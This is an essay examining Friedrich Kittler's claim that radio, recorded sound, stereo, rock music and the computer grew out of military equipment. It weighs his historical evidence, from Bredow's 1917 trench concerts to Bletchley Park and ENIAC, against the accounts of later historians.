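# Friedrich Kittler's thesis that media technologies originate as military equipment

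## What Kittler claimed, and the wartime radio episode behind the phrase

Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011) was a German literary scholar and media theorist who argued that radio, recorded sound and the computer came out of war, and that civilian entertainment runs on technology made for armies. He was from Rochlitz, a small town in Saxony, moved to the Black Forest with his family in 1958, and studied German, Romance studies and philosophy. Winthrop-Young (2011), in *Kittler and the Media*, divides his career into three stages: literature in the 1970s, media technology from the early 1980s, and finally ancient Greek systems of letters, numbers and musical notes. The thesis about war belongs to the second. Winthrop-Young, who helped translate Kittler into English, also warns that he "generously indulges in provocations and exaggerations". This warning matters because readers usually encounter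 the thesis as a one-line provocation, without the history Kittler presented with it.

Kittler gives that history in *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (1986; draft English translation 1997), which Stanford University Press published in English in 1999. The preface opens with "Media determine our situation". Near its end, Kittler cites the maxim that war is the father of all things, which he found in the half-burnt minutes of the German Army High Command's last conferences, in 1945. The maxim is a very free version of a line by the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and here it means that war produces most technological inventions.

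Later in the book Kittler divides the history of media into three phases. *Kittler's Theory of Misuse*, by his critics Goldstrasz and Pantle, quotes the passage in full. The first phase, beginning with the American Civil War, produced storage media: film for images, the gramophone for sound and the typewriter for text. The second, beginning with the First World War, produced ways to transmit what those media had stored, chiefly radio and television. In the third, since the Second World War, the computer has turned the typewriter's design into a machine for calculating anything calculable. The scheme dates each phase by a war without showing that the war caused it. Edison demonstrated his phonograph in December 1877, twelve years after the Civil War ended. Kittler himself writes that Edison was trying to get more traffic through expensive telegraph and telephone cables, and he mentions no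 army. He does put an army at the centre of his account of radio.

### Records for the trenches

The story appears in the chapter on the gramophone, because Kittler sees early broadcasting (sending one programme to many receivers that cannot answer) mainly as a way of distributing records. After three years of trench warfare, he writes, some military staffs took pity on their men, among them British staffs in Flanders and a German one at Rethel in the Ardennes. The men in the trenches owned no radios, but they did have army wireless sets. From May 1917 Hans Bredow, an engineer who later ran German broadcasting, sent them records and newspaper readings using a primitive transmitter built around a vacuum tube, which amplifies or switches a current. Then a higher command heard about it and forbade the "abuse of army equipment" for any more music or speech. The German phrase, *Missbrauch von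 Heeresgerät*, could equally be translated as "misuse of army equipment".

Kittler moves from this order to a theory in one sentence, writing that the entertainment industry is such a misuse "in any conceivable sense of the word". His small-scale example is a Cologne music studio that worked with discarded US Army electronics in the 1950s. He says the same holds on a large scale, citing the founding of German radio.

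The anecdote's setting is sound, but the wording of the ban is less reliable. Mathis and Titze (2021), in *100 Years of Wireless Telephony in Germany*, note that the headquarters of the German First Army moved to Rethel on 12 April 1917, a few weeks before the concerts. The engineers' association IEEE records that Bredow and Alexander Meissner, the inventor of an important tube circuit, tested speech transmission with mobile military tube sets during the war. The wording of the ban probably comes from Bredow, whose accounts of himself historians have distrusted since 1963, when Winfried Lerg published the standard history of how German broadcasting began. According to Mathis and Titze, Bredow had portrayed himself flatteringly in print from the start of his career.

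Kittler also calls Bredow a pre-war engineer of the electrical company AEG. By 1908, however, Bredow was commercial director of Telefunken, the leading German wireless firm, in which AEG was a partner. He was therefore already a wireless executive when he played records to the troops. In a 1954 interview presented in Leibniz-HBI's *Hans Bredow on the Beginnings of Broadcasting*, he said he had begun his experiments before the war. Egbert von Lepel is another possible link to pre-war radio. Mathis and Titze count him among the people who took first steps towards broadcasting entertainment in America, in 1909. The army posted him to the First Army's high command, probably in April 1917. There is no proof that he helped with the concerts, but people who already had the idea of sending music by wireless may well have brought it to Rethel.

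### Three claims inside one phrase

Even if every detail is true, the order shows only that an officer thought concerts were an improper use of a transmitter, not where transmitters came from or what became of them later. Kittler's phrase covers at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The *invention claim* is that people first devised the medium for military use. Kittler makes this claim about radio in a 1998 lecture, where he says in passing that it was "at first strictly military". The weaker *development claim* is that war turned an existing invention into something reliable that factories could mass-produce. The 1986 book mostly argues this second claim. Kittler writes there that a world war "had to break out" before engineers switched from older transmitters to tubes and industry could mass-produce what had been an experiment. The *persistence claim* is that a medium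 keeps its military function after civilians take it over, for instance by training its users for the next war or by keeping a channel open for commands.

The word "misuse" conflicts with the idea that army equipment keeps its military purpose when it is used for entertainment. To misuse a thing is to turn it away from its purpose, which is what the officer who stopped the concerts was complaining about. If entertainment is a misuse of army equipment, then the equipment stops doing the army's work while the music plays. Kittler seems to want to make both claims, and readers who take the phrase as a single thesis tend to accept both.

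### Who radio was for before 1914

The invention claim fails for radio, and most of the facts against it are in Kittler's own chapter. He writes that Reginald Fessenden transmitted speech and music from Brant Rock, Massachusetts, on Christmas Eve 1906, reportedly including a record of Handel's *Messiah*, and that only wireless operators on ships could hear it. He also concedes that Robert von Lieben and Lee de Forest developed the vacuum tube well before the war. De Forest was sending speech and music experimentally in 1907, though his equipment was too poor for a working service. On 5 March that year, he wrote in his diary that his happy task was to "distribute sweet melody broadcast over the city and sea". Mathis (2024), in *The Long Road to Entertainment Radio Broadcasting in Germany*, thinks he was probably the first to use the word "broadcast" for such a service.

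What Kittler can point to is Adolf Slaby, the Berlin professor whose work on wireless served, as he puts it, the emperor and his navy. This is true as far as it goes. The German forces began wireless trials in 1899, and the navy placed the first orders for the arc transmitters (which used a continuously burning electric arc to generate radio waves) that the Berlin company C. Lorenz built under Danish patents. But Slaby had got his start by copying. The chief engineer of the British Post Office, a civilian, invited him to watch Guglielmo Marconi's experiments, and he went home and rebuilt the apparatus, which one historian regards as possible espionage. He showed it to the Kaiser in 1897. Behind Marconi stood the physicist Heinrich Hertz, who discovered radio waves in 1886–87 and at first rejected the suggestion that anyone might send messages with them. (Kittler's date of 1903 for Slaby's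 transmission of a Caruso record by a Danish arc method also looks early: Telefunken's engineers inspected that transmitter in Copenhagen only at Easter 1906, and the firm turned the patents down.)

Armies and navies were early and important customers for radio, alongside shipping companies. The big German stations at Norddeich and Nauen carried civilian traffic with ships until the navy took them over in August 1914.

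Broadcasting has even less of a military origin than wireless in general. The armed forces wanted a message to go from one sender to one recipient, so they considered it a defect that radio waves reach everyone within range. Mathis describes how they developed codes to get around this. The German navy rejected wireless telephony (speech by radio) for the same reason. Entertainment for many listeners at once had its precedent in a civilian service, the Paris *Théâtrophone*, which carried opera to subscribers by telephone wire from 1889.

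### What the war did for the tube

The development claim is much stronger. Kittler's evidence is that the German signal corps grew from 550 officers and 5,800 men at the start of the war to 185,000 men at its end, and that the army gave the development of amplifier tubes the highest priority. The new weapons, aircraft and submarines, needed radio because they could not trail a wire behind them. Tanks needed it too, but they kept losing their antennas in the barbed wire and had to fall back on carrier pigeons.

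The troop figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The corps that took the field in August 1914 seems to have numbered nearer 25,000 than 5,800, which would make the growth about sevenfold instead of thirtyfold. Most of these men also had nothing to do with radio. Mathis estimates that about 20,000 of the almost 190,000 signal troops at the end of the war were trained radio operators. The figures also count soldiers, while the argument is about tubes. Germany is an awkward example for Kittler here, because its army equipped the central wireless station it built at Königs Wusterhausen, outside Berlin, with spark and arc transmitters, both pre-war designs. The Allies were the ones who excelled in tubes, and Mathis and Titze think the Allies were probably right to count their tube-based telegraph and telephone systems among the main causes of their victory.

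The war also held radio back. On 1 August 1914 the German war ministry shut the station at Eberswalde, where Lorenz's engineers had been improving speech transmission and had already sent music. Soldiers guarded the station, and experiments resumed only in August 1918. All the warring countries banned private wireless. Mathis points out that tubes of usable quality arrived in 1914, just when European civilians lost the right to use them.

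The United States stayed out of the war until April 1917, so it offers a rough comparison. American amateurs could read about de Forest's tubes in magazines and buy the tubes themselves. By 1917 there were 13,581 licensed amateurs and, by one historian's estimate, more than 150,000 illegal stations. In 1916 one of the magazines described a young Californian, Earl Hanson, who was playing phonograph concerts by wireless to friends and neighbours within about a mile of his house. This was a local fad, not a mass medium, but Hanson was doing without an army what Bredow did at Rethel a year later.

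Radio broadcasting developed quickly after the war. The US government lifted its restrictions on amateurs on 1 October 1919. Sixteen days later Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, began testing a home-made tube set, which he soon used to broadcast concerts of recorded music. Westinghouse turned his hobby into the station KDKA in 1920. The number of American stations rose from 28 in January 1922 to 539 that October. In the Netherlands, which had been neutral, Hanso Idzerda obtained a licence in August 1919 and broadcast a musical evening on 6 November, using tubes from Philips.

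The war certainly accounts for some of this speed. Mathis and Titze trace broadcasting directly to manufacturers who had depended on military orders and now needed something else to sell. In America, the wartime wish to be free of foreign firms in a crucial technology led to the Radio Corporation of America, which brought together patents that rival companies had held. The American case is a better argument for the development claim than anything Kittler offers from the German side, and it supports the view that war made the tube cheap and common sooner. Goldstrasz and Pantle take Kittler to mean something stronger, that without the war radio would have gathered dust in university basements. The example of the amateurs makes that very hard to believe.

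### The operators of 1918

Kittler's large-scale case begins with Germany's collapse in November 1918, when, he writes, the army's 190,000 radio operators went home and kept their equipment. With support from the Independent Socialists, who stood to the left of the governing Social Democrats, the signal corps' technical inspectorate set up a central radio office (*Zentralfunkleitung*), and on 25 November the workers' and soldiers' councils licensed it to broadcast. Bredow mounted a "counterattack", and Germany, in Kittler's telling, got entertainment radio simply to prevent anarchists from misusing army sets.

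The revolt was real, though the number of operators is about nine times too high. Revolutionaries occupied Königs Wusterhausen and sent messages from it. The councils wanted a wireless service independent of the post office, and they wanted the army's operators to keep their jobs. Lerg called the conditions perfect for a revolutionary situation. Bredow, who moved from Telefunken to the postal ministry early in 1919, outmanoeuvred the councils in a series of reorganisations, and by that autumn the post office had the whole wireless service back. He later mocked the affair as the *Funkerspuk*, the spook of the radio operators.

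The step from there to entertainment radio is harder to support, because the two are four years apart and Bredow did not want entertainment radio for most of that time. He planned a commercial news service. Newspapers and businesses would rent receivers fixed to one frequency, as they rented telephones, and by September 1922 such a service was sending spoken business news to about 400 customers. Eugen Nesper, a former colleague, had urged "telephony for everyone" on him in 1919 without success. In May 1922 the three main German wireless manufacturers applied to run stations on the American model. The next month Bredow conceded in an internal note that the new medium was undesirable in some respects but that Germany could not keep it out altogether. Mathis concludes that industry and the amateurs forced him to accept it. The state had responded to the rebellious operators by forbidding private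 radio, and it was still fining people for it in August 1923, two months before the first official broadcast.

Even this prohibition was older than the war, since it rested on a telegraph law of 1892 that the government had extended to wireless in 1908. The revolt probably hardened Bredow's determination to keep control, and Mathis makes the same point about his later politics.

Kittler has one good document for the persistence claim. In December 1923 the postal minister, Anton Höfle, listed the tasks of the new radio service: to entertain and educate the public, to bring in revenue, and to let the government reach everyone with official information, which might matter for state security. Only licensed citizens could own a set, and they could receive only what the state intended for them. Kittler himself added the remark that Höfle named the tasks in order of increasing importance. The state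 wanted to be able to reach its population, which is understandable after the events of 1918. But it is doubtful that this was a *military* function, since a civilian ministry ran the service and the danger it had in mind was domestic.

In the 1998 lecture *On the History of the Theory of Information Warfare*, Kittler summed this up by describing radio as the military radio of the First World War "minus the talkback-capability". The German licence rules partly support him, since a public of listeners who may not transmit is a political arrangement as much as a technical one. But the formula describes the origins of German broadcasting poorly, because the German army relied mainly on telegraphy and distrusted speech by radio. Without the ability to reply, its system would have offered little more than bulletins in Morse code. Lerg objected more generally to treating a channel as if it were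 already a medium, because people who test a transmitter want answers from whoever picks up the signal, while a broadcaster wants to inform or amuse an audience. The formula fits the Allied side better. In February 1919 Edward Craft and Edwin Colpitts, engineers from the American telephone industry that had supplied the Allied armies, listed the peacetime uses of the radio telephone. They included broadcasting news, weather and warnings to whole groups of people, and observed that it would be an advantage for this purpose that anyone could listen in.

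## Tape, stereo, FM and rock music

In Kittler's account, radio was the first misuse of army equipment and rock music was the next. Rock needed far better sound than early radio could offer, and he traces that sound to the Second World War, particularly to magnetic tape, stereo, FM broadcasting and high-fidelity records. All of these existed in some form before 1939, so his thesis is weak as a claim about their invention. It is stronger as a claim about their development, though often for reasons he does not give.

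### Magnetic tape

A tape recorder draws a strip coated with magnetic powder past an electromagnet. The current from the microphone varies the magnet's strength, which leaves a magnetic trace of the sound along the strip. Valdemar Poulsen, the Danish engineer behind the arc transmitters that the German navy later ordered, had done the same with steel wire in 1898. His recordings were faint and distorted, partly because magnetic materials hardly respond to a weak signal and then respond out of proportion to a stronger one. Engineers correct this with high-frequency bias, mixing the sound signal with an alternating current far above the range of hearing. This current keeps reversing the material's magnetization, so the magnetism left on the tape follows the sound closely.

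Kittler writes that technicians at BASF and AEG found this method by chance in 1940, which made Poulsen's experiment usable. He connects the resulting machine, AEG's Magnetophon, with the needs of war reporters. A disc cutter has to stand level and still, so reporters could not use one in a tank, an aircraft or a submarine. He quotes Hasso von Wedel, the army's head of propaganda, who recalled that reporting changed once there was a Magnetophon "thoroughly designed for the purpose of war reports".

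Wedel was probably thinking of portable models, because the Magnetophon itself was a civilian product from before the war. Fritz Pfleumer, an engineer in Dresden who had worked out how to put bronze bands on cigarette papers, patented a tape coated with iron powder in 1928. AEG took up the idea in 1932, BASF made the tape, and AEG showed the machine at the Berlin radio exhibition in August 1935. A year later BASF used a Magnetophon to record Thomas Beecham and the London Philharmonic in BASF's own concert hall. By then the BBC was recording programmes on steel tape.

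Kittler dates bias correctly but credits the wrong firms. Walter Weber and Hans Joachim von Braunmühl discovered it at the German national broadcaster, apparently when a faulty amplifier began to oscillate during Weber's experiments and the recording improved. They wanted a tape good enough to replace discs on the air. This still partly supports Kittler's thesis, since the broadcaster answered to Goebbels's propaganda ministry in wartime. He could also have cited two engineers working for the US Navy who patented a form of bias for wire recording in 1927, although little came of it. The broadcaster in Berlin used its improved machines heavily for music, and its engineers made stereo tapes, including one of a Beethoven piano concerto with anti-aircraft guns faintly audible behind the soloist.

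Kittler's best example of a military use for tape is from German military intelligence, the Abwehr. Experienced operators can recognise each other by the way they tap out Morse code. According to Kittler, the Abwehr taped its agents' "handwriting" before sending them abroad, so that it could later tell whether an enemy had taken over the transmitter. When it captured British agents in the Netherlands and forced them to keep transmitting, it taped and checked their messages too. Some fifty agents died as a result of the deception. The Abwehr was using an existing technology, so the example does not show that tape recording originated as military equipment.

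The war had more effect on what happened to the machines afterwards. Jack Mullin, an American signals officer, found improved Magnetophons at a radio station near Frankfurt in 1945 and sent two home to California in pieces. The singer Bing Crosby, tired of performing his weekly radio show live, hired him in 1947, and the small firm Ampex released its own version of the machine the next year. The Allies had seized the German patents. Kittler is right that captured tape recorders stimulated the American music business. Without the occupation, American companies would have had to license the German design or spend years developing their own. But the machine the army moved to America had been a broadcaster's, and Crosby paid for the next stage of its development.

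### Stereo and the bomber pilots

Stereo sends slightly different signals to the two ears, and the listener uses the differences to locate the sound. Kittler says the first consumers of stereo headphones were German bomber pilots in 1940. He describes one transmitter on the coast facing Britain sending Morse dashes to the pilot's right ear and another sending dots to the left. Over the target, in his account, the two streams merged into a single note in the middle of the pilot's head, a "hypnotic command" to drop the bombs.

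The actual system was older and simpler. Bauer (2004), in *Some historical and technical aspects of radio navigation, in Germany*, traces it to a 1907 patent by Otto Scheller of the Berlin firm Lorenz. A single transmitter feeds two overlapping radiation patterns in turn. Each pattern carries a Morse rhythm that fills the gaps in the other. To one side of the centre line, an aircraft receives one rhythm more strongly. On the line both are equally strong, and the pilot hears a continuous tone. In the 1930s Lorenz developed this into a landing aid that guided airliners to the runway in fog, with dots on one side and dashes on the other.

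Hans Plendl, of the German aviation research establishment, suggested in 1933 that the air force could use the Lorenz landing beam for bombing, and the first trials used two commercial Lorenz sets. The landing beam was much too wide for bombing, spreading to about 8 kilometres at a distance of 100 kilometres. Plendl's team narrowed it, and in December 1936 they could put most bombs inside a square 300 metres across after a guided flight of 350 kilometres. Knickebein, a simpler system that Telefunken developed in 1939–40, worked in the civil landing band and could use Lorenz components. Bauer describes this as the adoption of civil technology for military purposes, whereas Kittler's thesis is that media technologies originate as military equipment.

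The dots and dashes also cannot have reached separate ears. They shared one frequency and one tone, so the receiver produced a single mixed signal that the headset could not have split into left and right. HistoryNet, a history website, likewise describes the pilot listening to one stream of Morse that became a steady tone when the plane was on course. Kittler seems to have confused the two halves of a beam with the two beams that the bombers used. The first beam marked the route, and a second, from another site, crossed it near the target. Crews would have heard the steady note while still over the Channel, so it cannot have been the order to drop the bombs.

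Coventry is an especially bad example because the pilots who led the raid in November 1940 hardly depended on their ears. Their aircraft carried Plendl's more precise system, X-Gerät, in which an instrument turned the dots and dashes into the movement of a needle. The crew started a special clock as they crossed the last beams, and the clock released the bombs.

Kittler adds that British intelligence could not receive the beams because they lay beyond the VHF range, and that Churchill later refused to evacuate Coventry to avoid revealing what he knew. In fact, the Knickebein beams were at about 31 megahertz, near the bottom of VHF, and the British found them in June 1940 using an American amateur-radio set from a London shop. The Coventry story became popular after the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham published his memoirs in 1974, but historians have generally rejected it.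 British intelligence expected a large raid but had not reliably identified the city, and Churchill thought the target would be London. The British also tried to jam the beams that night, which risked revealing that they knew about them. The jamming failed because it used a 1,500-hertz tone and the German receivers filtered out everything except 2,000 hertz. In *Operation Valhalla*, an English collection of Kittler's writings on war, the editors document other mistakes of his.

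Stereo already had a civilian history by 1940, and Kittler himself mentions its beginning. In 1881 visitors to an exhibition in Paris could hear singers move about the stage of the Opera by holding a telephone to each ear, each wired to a different microphone on the stage. In December 1931 Alan Blumlein, an engineer at the record company EMI, applied for a patent on stereo recording that included a way to cut two channels into one groove. He is said to have had the idea in a cinema, where the voices did not come from the actors' side of the screen. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, made stereo recordings of the Philadelphia Orchestra in the early 1930s, and in 1933 relayed one of its concerts to Washington over three channels. Walt Disney's *Fantasia* opened in New York with multichannel sound the day before the Coventry raid. Because of the war, Blumlein left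 recording to work on radar, and he died in 1942 when the bomber carrying his test equipment crashed.

Kittler's own chapter contains a better military precedent for stereo. During the First World War, the musicologist Erich von Hornbostel worked on listening devices with large horns that let soldiers locate enemy guns by ear. These devices depended on the difference between the sounds reaching each ear, so they are much closer to stereo than the bomber's headset is, though no one has shown that they led to the stereo record.

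### FM, high fidelity and the studio

An AM transmitter carries sound by varying the strength of a radio wave, and an FM transmitter by varying its frequency. Lightning and electric motors mostly disturb the strength of a wave, so an FM receiver can ignore much of the noise they cause. Good FM also needs wide channels, which fit only at very high frequencies. Kittler objects to histories that treat FM as a commercial discovery of the 1950s. He points instead to Heinz Guderian's tank crews, who kept in touch by very-high-frequency radio during the blitzkrieg, and to the army signals chief Erich Fellgiebel, who used multiplexing (sending several signals over one channel) to control the invasion of Russia.

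Kittler is right that FM predates the 1950s, but its inventor was Edwin Armstrong, an American who received his main FM patents in December 1933. Armstrong demonstrated the system publicly in 1935 and had his own station on the air in New Jersey before the war. The standard German tank radios used AM, while American tanks carried FM, and Armstrong let the army use his patents free of charge. The confusion probably comes from the German abbreviation UKW, for "ultra-short wave", which names the frequency band but in everyday speech also means FM radio.

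For multiplexing, too, Kittler missed a better example. In 1910 George Squier of the US Army Signal Corps showed how to send several telephone conversations along one wire by giving each its own carrier frequency. He later founded the company that became Muzak.

The war had mixed effects on FM broadcasting. The American government stopped the building of new stations in 1942, and in 1945 the regulator moved FM to a different band, which made existing receivers useless. In West Germany, defeat helped FM because an international conference in Copenhagen in 1948 left the occupied country with few good medium-wave frequencies, so its broadcasters turned to FM earlier than most of their neighbours. The war therefore influenced the radio that Kittler's generation grew up with through the allocation of frequencies rather than through tank radio.

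High-fidelity records are Kittler's strongest case for the development claim. He quotes a history of the phonograph, according to which the RAF's Coastal Command asked Decca for training records that would teach crews to tell German submarines from British ones. The differences were faint details of sound that ordinary records lost. Decca's engineer Arthur Haddy extended the range of the recording equipment to capture them, and Decca later sold the improvement to the public as "full frequency range" recording. A military request thus led to a better consumer product. But wider range was already an established goal, since Bell Labs had recorded up to about 10,000 hertz in the early 1930s, double the range of the first electrical recordings. The RAF gave Decca a reason to reach that goal during the war, when it might otherwise have waited.

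After the war Decca had a commercial reason to keep improving its sound, which distinguished it from EMI. In *Friedrich A. Kittler*, Heilmann and Schröter (2024) describe Kittler's history of media as one of escalation, in which each innovation is meant to outdo the last. They point out that he attributes this escalation mainly to military rivalry, but that market competition can also produce it.

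The vocoder has a similar history to tape. Homer Dudley began work on it at Bell Labs in 1928, hoping to fit more conversations into a telephone cable. His device divides speech into frequency bands and measures the strength of each. It sends only those slowly changing measurements and the pitch, and a machine at the other end rebuilds the voice. This turned out to be useful for secrecy, because a few measurements are easier to encrypt than a whole sound wave. From 1943 the Allies used a vocoder in SIGSALY, a telephone system for their leaders. The key was random noise recorded on matching pairs of phonograph records. Kittler calls the device "Turing's vocoder", but Turing was involved as a visiting expert.

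Karlheinz Stockhausen's oscillators are weaker support for the thesis. Kittler gives no source for his statement that the Cologne studio's generators, filter and amplifier were US Army surplus. They were standard measuring instruments, the kind any large broadcaster kept for testing its lines. Some may have come from the Americans, who left a lot of equipment in Germany. That would explain how a radio station got its equipment in the 1950s, but it would hardly explain the origin of electronic music.

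### Rock as training and as resistance

Kittler devoted an essay to rock, "Rock Music: A Misuse of Military Equipment", which is available in English in *The Truth of the Technological World*. The 1986 book sets out the argument at length, and it is the most ambitious form of the persistence claim. Kittler argues that wartime equipment taught pilots and submarine hunters to react to what they heard. The same kinds of equipment then moved into living rooms, cars and concert halls, where, he writes, their misuse "adapts ears and reaction speeds to World War n+1". In his account, drivers with loud stereos and traffic reports rehearse the blitzkrieg, and a touring band's trucks do every night what the Nazi party needed a convoy of eighty loudspeaker vehicles to do in 1936.

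Kittler's main example is "Yellow Submarine". He hears the engine noises and the brass band moving between the loudspeakers as a continuation of submarine detection, and concludes that people between stereo speakers are as controllable as bomber pilots. However, the British single of 1966 was in mono, so many of its first listeners heard no such movement. Stereo was also still rare among the young. Siegfried (2011), in *„…als explodierte gerade ein Elektrizitätswerk“*, a study of sound and revolt in West Germany, reports that only 11 per cent of men in their twenties owned a stereo system in the spring of 1969. Among readers of two left-leaning magazines the figure was 17 per cent. Siegfried does support Kittler on one point, that headphones gave listeners the impression that the sound arose inside their own heads, but feeling surrounded by a sound does not mean obeying it.

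The same chapter also presents rock as a way of fighting back. Kittler takes this idea from the American novelist William Burroughs, who cut up and rearranged tapes as he did texts. Burroughs's method for attacking a politician uses three tape recorders. The first holds the politician's speeches, edited to bring out every stammer; the second holds a recording from his bedroom; and the third holds a chorus of disapproving voices. The attacker splices the recordings together at very short intervals and plays the result to the politician and his voters. Kittler explains the principle in terms of feedback. Negative feedback corrects deviations, as a thermostat does, and so is a means of control. Positive feedback amplifies them until the system howls, as it does when a guitarist leans an instrument against a loudspeaker. Kittler's advice is to "play to the powers that be their own melody", and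 he thinks that rock musicians were doing this when they took over the studios.

West German critics had made a similar argument before Kittler. Helmut Salzinger wrote in 1972–73 that rock was revolutionary because of how people produced it, regardless of its lyrics. He believed that the record industry thought it was merely selling a mass product but was distributing explosives that would bring down its own system. Siegfried shows that Salzinger based this on Walter Benjamin's hope that mass media could serve emancipation. Kittler puts the army where Salzinger had the record industry. He also rejects Benjamin's view that mass audiences absorbed art in a state of distraction, and says instead that rock is mobilisation.

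Rock can both prepare people for war and resist it if the two effects fall on different people. Musicians and engineers, who can cut the tape and overload the amplifier, would resist, while the audience at home would be trained. Kittler's text often suggests this division, with rebels at the mixing desk and listeners under hypnosis. But many listeners were not so passive. Siegfried describes teenagers who built their own guitars and amplifiers, and reports that almost one in five West Germans aged 14 to 21 played an instrument in 1965. Courts in Bavaria and Hamburg refused to tax beat shows as concerts, reasoning that a concert audience sits and listens, whereas audiences at beat shows shouted and danced.

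The other way to reconcile them is to treat resistance as a kind of war. Kittler quotes the maxim that there is basically only one game, war, and Burroughs's tapes are meant as weapons. On this reading, people who use military technology to resist still learn to fight. This is consistent, but it leaves resistance with no way out of the military world. It also makes the training claim very hard to refute, since obedience and rebellion would both confirm it. A testable version might be, for instance, that recruits who grew up with stereo learn to use sonar faster, but Kittler offers no evidence of that kind.

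Instead, Kittler offers mostly song lyrics. He treats Pink Floyd's *The Final Cut* as support because Roger Waters wrote it for his father, who died in the war, and because its first song calls the post-war era a dream. In an earlier essay, as the Dutch magazine Mediamatic summarises it, he read the band's "Brain Damage" as a circuit running between mixing desk, ear, brain and madness. These are good readings of songs about war and technology, but a theory that equipment matters more than the message cannot rest so heavily on lyrics, and those of *The Final Cut* protest against war.

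Jimi Hendrix fits the resistance half better. Kittler emphasizes Hendrix's time as a paratrooper in the 101st Airborne and a guitar that sounds like a machine gun. The army trained Hendrix before he became famous for his music. By 1969 he was using distortion and feedback to make the American national anthem sound like battle, which Siegfried interprets as taking a national symbol apart in the fire of the Vietnam War.

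## The computer as a product of codebreaking and ballistics

Kittler's thesis looks strongest for the computer, since armies and secret services paid for most of the first electronic machines. The computer is also the most important case for the thesis, because Kittler thinks it can do the work of every earlier medium, so if it came out of war, all digital media did too.

In the last chapter of *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, Kittler describes an arms race between codemakers and codebreakers. In a passage that Heilmann and Schröter quote, he writes that this escalation made it urgent to automate decryption. He saw Alan Turing's universal machine, which could take the place of any other machine, as made for this task. In the same book, he calls war the "beginning and end" of all artificial intelligence.

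Kittler goes further in his 1989 essay "The Artificial Intelligence of World War: Alan Turing". He argues that an enemy can beat any machine that follows an algorithm if the enemy's machine has all the same algorithms and some more, and that this decided the Second World War. In the 1998 lecture on information warfare, he describes the long history of "the weapon called telecommunications". On his account, the computer is the latest in a series of weapons. Revolutionary France brought engineering and the general staff together when it founded the École polytechnique in 1794, and in 1809 Napoleon won a campaign against Austria with the help of the optical telegraph.

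### The machines and who paid for them

Turing's universal machine came from mathematical logic and existed only on paper. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a definite method of deciding whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. To show that there is none, Turing had to define exactly what a definite method is. In 1936 he imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. One such machine can imitate any other if the other's table is written on its tape. Turing proved that no machine of this kind can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable.

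In the same year Emil Post, a logician in New York, had nearly the same idea. He imagined a mindless worker in an endless row of boxes, who can only mark a box, erase the mark, move left or right, and check whether a box is marked. Goldstrasz and Pantle (1997), in *Computers During World War Two*, use Post to argue that the theory of the computer owed nothing to military messages and would soon have appeared without Turing. Turing did notice a military use. In October 1936, when he had already finished the paper, he wrote to his mother that his work had a possible application to ciphers. He thought he could probably sell them to the government, but doubted the morality of doing so.

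Alan Turing designed the Bombe in 1939 for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. It attacked the Enigma, a German cipher machine whose rotors turned with each keystroke, so the same letter could come out differently each time. The codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained. The Bombe then ran through the 17,576 positions of three rotors and stopped wherever the guess led to no contradiction, and staff checked these stops by hand. It could do nothing else and was not a computer. Polish mathematicians had built a simpler codebreaking machine in 1938.

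Colossus was electronic and attacked a different cipher, which the German high command used for its most important messages. These were sent by teleprinter, with a cipher attachment made by the firm of Lorenz. A teleprinter turns each letter into five on-or-off signals, and the Lorenz machine added to these five more signals generated by a set of wheels. Colossus read the intercepted message from paper tape at 5,000 characters a second, generated the wheel patterns itself, and counted how often the combination showed the regularities of real text. If the count was high, the starting positions being tested for some of the wheels were probably right. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the British Post Office, designed Colossus with about 1,600 vacuum tubes, and it began operating early in 1944. Turing did not design it, though he had devised a method for attacking the Lorenz cipher by hand.

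These differences matter for Kittler's claim about who won the war. He wrote in 1998 that Bletchley Park's "first computers" could crack almost all the Wehrmacht's code machines shortly before the end of the war. But Colossus was built for only one of them. Most of the messages that helped the Allies against the U-boats were encrypted with Enigma, and the machine used to break them was not a computer. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, estimated that codebreaking of all kinds shortened the war by at least two years, but he did not think it had won the war by itself.

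ENIAC, the American machine, was built to calculate artillery tables, not to break codes. Gunners needed tables showing how to aim for each distance and type of weather, and one table could require some 3,000 trajectories. A person with a desk calculator took about twenty hours per trajectory, while ENIAC took thirty seconds. The US Army signed a contract for it with the University of Pennsylvania in June 1943 and eventually paid almost half a million dollars. John Mauchly, who proposed the machine, had wanted one for studying the weather, but he is unlikely to have found that much money in peacetime for a machine with 18,000 tubes. ENIAC was finished too late for the war, and its first large job, in December 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

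ENIAC's operators had to rewire it for each new problem. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had joined the project, described a successor that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data. Schröter (2004), in *Das Netz und die Virtuelle Realität*, connects this design with calculations for nuclear weapons, which supports the development claim. But he also attributes the commercial success of later computers to the design, because different customers could program the same machine for different purposes. This counts against the persistence claim, since a machine that anyone can reprogram need not keep its first task.

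Historians have also questioned whether Turing's 1936 paper mattered much to the people who built the first computers. In "Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer", a 2014 article mentioned on the anthropology of science and technology blog CASTAC (2015), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that they could do without it. There is no sign that Mauchly and his colleagues used the paper when they designed ENIAC. Von Neumann did know Turing's work, but historians still disagree about how much he took from it. If Haigh is right, Kittler's line from Turing's logic through Bletchley Park to the modern computer leaves out most of the engineering. That line is also weakened because the British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so few designers could learn from it directly.

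### Modelling the enemy

In the 1998 lecture, Kittler also claims that the intelligence of computers "as Turing and Shannon developed them" arose from "simulating enemy intelligence", not from modelling physical processes. In the German text (Ars Electronica 1998), he uses *Modellierung* (modelling) for both "simulating" and "modelling". The claim is partly a pun on "intelligence", which in English also means the information spies collect.

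The claim has some merit. A Bombe contained rows of drums wired like Enigma rotors, and Colossus reproduced the wheel patterns of the Lorenz machine. Both imitated an enemy device, though not an enemy's mind. But ENIAC, the most influential of the wartime machines, modelled a physical process, the flight of shells.

Kittler's evidence is a footnote to Turing's 1948 report on intelligent machinery. Turing says that cryptography may be the most rewarding field for such a machine, and compares the codebreaker's work with the physicist's. The cipher system corresponds to the laws of nature, the intercepted messages to the available evidence, and the day's key to a constant the physicist has to determine. He adds that machines working in discrete steps can handle cryptography very easily, but "physics not so easily".

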